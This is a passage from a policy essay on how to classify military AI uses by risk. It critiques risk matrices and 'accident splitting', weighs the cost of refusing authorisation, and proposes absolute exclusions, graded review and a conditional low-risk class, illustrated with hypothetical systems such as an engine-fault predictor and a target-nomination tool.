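According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a single cell in a matrix often covers risks that differ by a factor of 100, because each band on both scales is ten times the one before. The guidance recommends matrices for deciding which of a system's risks need attention first. It warns against using them to compare different systems, or as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues. Dividing military AI into benign and risky uses with a matrix would mean using it in both of the ways the guidance warns against.

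Boundaries between cells in a risk matrix can also distort what people do about a risk. In studies by the Winton Centre, a Cambridge research group on risk communication, colours biased people, especially the highly numerate, towards changes that moved a risk into a differently coloured cell. In the illustrative matrix by Blanchard and colleagues, cutting the chance of a major harm from 21% to 19% lowers the rating from high to low, while cutting it from 19% to 1% leaves it low. A team that wants a better rating therefore has an incentive to stop at 19%. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) found that better labels on the scales improved understanding, though a matrix was not always clearer than plain text.

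Even a perfect grid would depend on the estimates that people put into it. *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (Leveson, 2019) compares official assessments of American military equipment with those from STPA, Leveson's method for tracing how people, software and machines can interact unsafely. The official assessment of a Black Hawk helicopter rated the loss of displayed flight information as catastrophic but improbable, partly because there was backup hardware, though backups do not help if they share a design flaw. The assessment also considered failures one at a time and assumed that pilots would respond correctly. In another case, officials ignored the STPA analysis of a naval vessel, which collided with a nuclear submarine within two months of entering service.

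Leveson calls her evidence anecdotal, and she is promoting her own method. But her proposed fix, judging likelihood by the strength of the controls against a hazard, suits military AI, where nobody can estimate likelihood well. For System C, assessors would ask whether reviewers have independent evidence, enough time and the authority to say no, instead of guessing the probability of a wrongful strike.

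### Who sets the limit

Even if everyone agrees that System C will lead to five wrongful strikes in a campaign, no measurement can show whether five is tolerable. Blanchard and colleagues mention a British approach to safety that classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. Its guiding standard is to make a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and people can disagree about how much cost or delay is reasonable.

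They can also disagree about whose safety comes first. In the ethics of war, a duty of "due care" requires soldiers to accept more danger to themselves to spare civilians. An army that judged C only by the lives of its own troops would set a different limit from one that accepted this duty. Civilians who live near the targets bear much of the risk and usually can't vote in the attacker's country.

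Such choices can be hidden inside a technical score. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a civilian tool that combines a model's safety score, s, with a measure of its capability, c:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

A higher result means less risk, and the weight w is a setting on the dashboard. A made-up model with a safety score of 90 and a capability score of 60 gets a result of 90 if w is 0, 60 if w is 0.5 and 40 if w is 1. The model is the same each time, so the result changes only with how far the person who sets the weight decides capability alone should count as a danger.

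People who disagree about the limit can still agree on much of the ranking. A general who would tolerate five wrongful strikes and a critic who would tolerate none can agree to examine C before A. Humanitarian law also prohibits some options, such as deliberate attacks on civilians, even if a majority supports them. For the rest, a named authority should state the limit and the reasons for it, so that critics know what to dispute and with whom. Foreign civilians would still have no vote, but humanitarian groups and lawmakers could argue on their behalf.

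### Who gains from a low rating

Developers have a motive to seek a low rating, because it spares their product months of review and lets them sell it sooner. Officials who want the product have a similar motive. The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance warns that experts who know the matrix may, even unconsciously, choose estimates that attract less scrutiny from managers.

It also describes "accident splitting", in which a team divides one accident into several that each look less likely. An older British standard puts a "critical" accident in the top risk class if it is "probable" and in the next class down if it is "occasional". A team could replace "System C contributes to a wrongful strike" with separate entries for outdated records, mistaken identities and mistranslated messages. Each entry might count as "occasional", which would lower the rating even though the same number of people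 would die.

A ministry can make this harder by having someone outside the project define the accidents and do the rating, and by preferring criteria that depend on facts. Japan's test, for example, is whether an output affects a destructive function. People can still argue about where a system ends, but the test leaves less room for argument than an estimated probability does. Neither measure removes the pressure on a ministry impatient for the product, so outsiders need to see some of the ratings.

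Reviewers can have the opposite bias, because they may face an inquiry if they approve a tool that later contributes to a massacre, but probably nobody will ever know if they reject one that would have prevented a massacre.

### The cost of refusing

Kwik calls refusing to authorise a system the most effective way to reduce its risk. Refusal does prevent the harm that the system itself would cause, but the war continues without the system's benefits. If an air force refuses System A, some crews will fly aircraft with faults that the system would have found.

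For System C, the comparison depends on how many targets the army attacks. All the figures here are made up:

| Situation | Nominations | Wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | 200 | 10% | 80% | 4 |
| With C | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 5 |
| With C and a limit on nominations | 200 | 5% | 90% | 1 |

C reduces the harm per nomination by three-quarters, but total harm rises because it makes five times as many nominations. If the number of nominations were capped at its original level, wrongful strikes would fall by three-quarters. The humanitarian argument therefore supports C only with that limit. A commander could answer that more strikes would end the war sooner and save lives overall. That may be true in some wars, but it is a prediction about the enemy that software testing cannot confirm.

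The old procedure is also not the only alternative to C. An army could hire more analysts, or buy software that only flags outdated records like the one that listed the school in Minab as a military building. A fair comparison would set C against the best of these options. It would also use a fixed date, because once an army has come to rely on C and moved its analysts to other jobs, working without C will look dangerous only because the army gave up its ability to do so.

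The loss of useful tools is a strong objection to any scheme that forbids every system it classes as risky. The objection is weaker against a scheme that requires extra review, which delays a useful tool by weeks or months and may improve it.

### Exclusions, graded review and a conditional low-risk class

The most defensible scheme combines a few absolute exclusions, a review that gets stricter as the possible harm grows, and a low-risk class whose members must keep meeting certain conditions.

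Exclusions work best when they name an act. A ban on letting AI decide to launch a nuclear weapon can be applied without estimating probabilities, and a developer can't escape it by splitting accidents into narrower categories. A ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, predictability is a matter of degree, so someone has to choose a cut-off. They add that a very unpredictable device might be acceptable if it could do almost no harm. Exclusions also settle few everyday cases, since most military AI falls well outside them.

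Graded review covers uses that could contribute to serious harm. System C would need an outside check of its data, a limit on nominations and regular tests of whether officers reject false ones. System D would need limits on area and time, and tests of what it does when it loses sight of its target.

A use would qualify as low-risk only while all of these conditions held:

- nobody uses the output to find, choose, check or attack a target, whether directly or through a shared database;
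- people can check important outputs against independent evidence, and have time to do so;
- the safeguards that existed before the AI are still in place, so that one missed error does not remove the last protection;
- someone has confirmed, by a fixed date, that the data still suit the present conditions.

If a use stopped meeting a condition, it would leave the class until a reviewer had examined it. *Stop Saying “AI”* takes a similar view of automated aerial refuelling, arguing that it would probably raise few ethical problems. The paper notes a possible danger to civilian aircraft and people on the ground, which simple limits on operation might address.

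| System | Absolute exclusion | Graded review | Conditional low-risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: predicts engine faults | No | Only if a condition fails | Yes, while mechanics still carry out routine inspections |
| B: marks changes in satellite images | No | When it helps anyone look for targets | Yes for relief work, if targeting staff cannot use its marks |
| C: nominates targets | Not by itself, but perhaps if nobody approves its entries | Always, at the strictest level | Never |
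| D: finishes an attack without a link | If the rules ban autonomous attacks on people and it hunts for a person | Always, and more strictly if it may search for a lost target | Never |

B can fall into two classes on the same day depending on how it is used, which shows why the scheme classifies uses. No level of performance can make C or D low-risk, but good performance can make them acceptable after review.

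### When System A stops being benign

System A can leave the low-risk class without any change to its software. Suppose 50 dangerous faults develop in a fleet each year. A finds 90% of them, and routine inspections find 90% of the rest. On average, one fault goes undetected every two years. If the air force trusts A enough to cancel the inspections, five faults go undetected every year, ten times the previous rate.

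The true figure could be worse because, as *Stop Saying “AI”* notes, a catastrophic failure often destroys the data along with the aircraft. A model trained on the surviving records may therefore be weakest on the faults that kill people, and tests on the same records would not reveal this weakness.

War also changes how crews fly and maintain their aircraft. An enemy that bombs the main runways may force transports onto rough airstrips, which will damage engines in ways that are rare in the old records. In a war of attrition, commanders may want only minimal repairs on aircraft they expect to lose soon, and A's recommendations would no longer fit their plans. The air force would have to retrain the model or stop relying on it.

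A, the engine-fault predictor, could come closer to the use of force if its forecasts went to new users. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose decision support for the 72-hour cycle in which American planners schedule air missions. If A's forecasts went into such a system, they would help determine which aircraft are available for a plan that also includes air strikes. That would justify a fresh review, though probably not the strictest one. If intelligence staff obtained an enemy's repair records and used A to predict which enemy transports would be stuck on the ground, A would be helping them find targets. It would then need the same kind of review that System B needs when used to look for missile shelters.

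### Challenging a classification

None of this produces an exact rule. "Time to check" and "suit the present conditions" require judgement, and two honest reviewers could disagree about them. But exactness does not guarantee a correct classification. Any two clerks would give the same ratings using the grid with cut-offs at 0.5, yet the grid puts the larger risk in the lower class. Humanitarian law sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm, but lawyers can still examine a commander's reasons and find them inadequate.

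Consistency means applying the same reason from one case to the next. For example, if a ministry exempts System C because a person makes the decision, it must also exempt remotely piloted armed drones or give a further reason that critics can judge.

Critics need to know a system's risk class, the reasons for it, the conditions it depends on and the date of the last check. A ministry could publish this information for uses such as System A. For secret uses, it could publish totals and let cleared inspectors or lawmakers see the details. People inside the armed forces are often the first to notice that a condition has failed, so they need a safe way to report it. A mechanic who learned that the air force had cancelled routine inspections could then have System A reclassified without proving that an aircraft was likely to crash.
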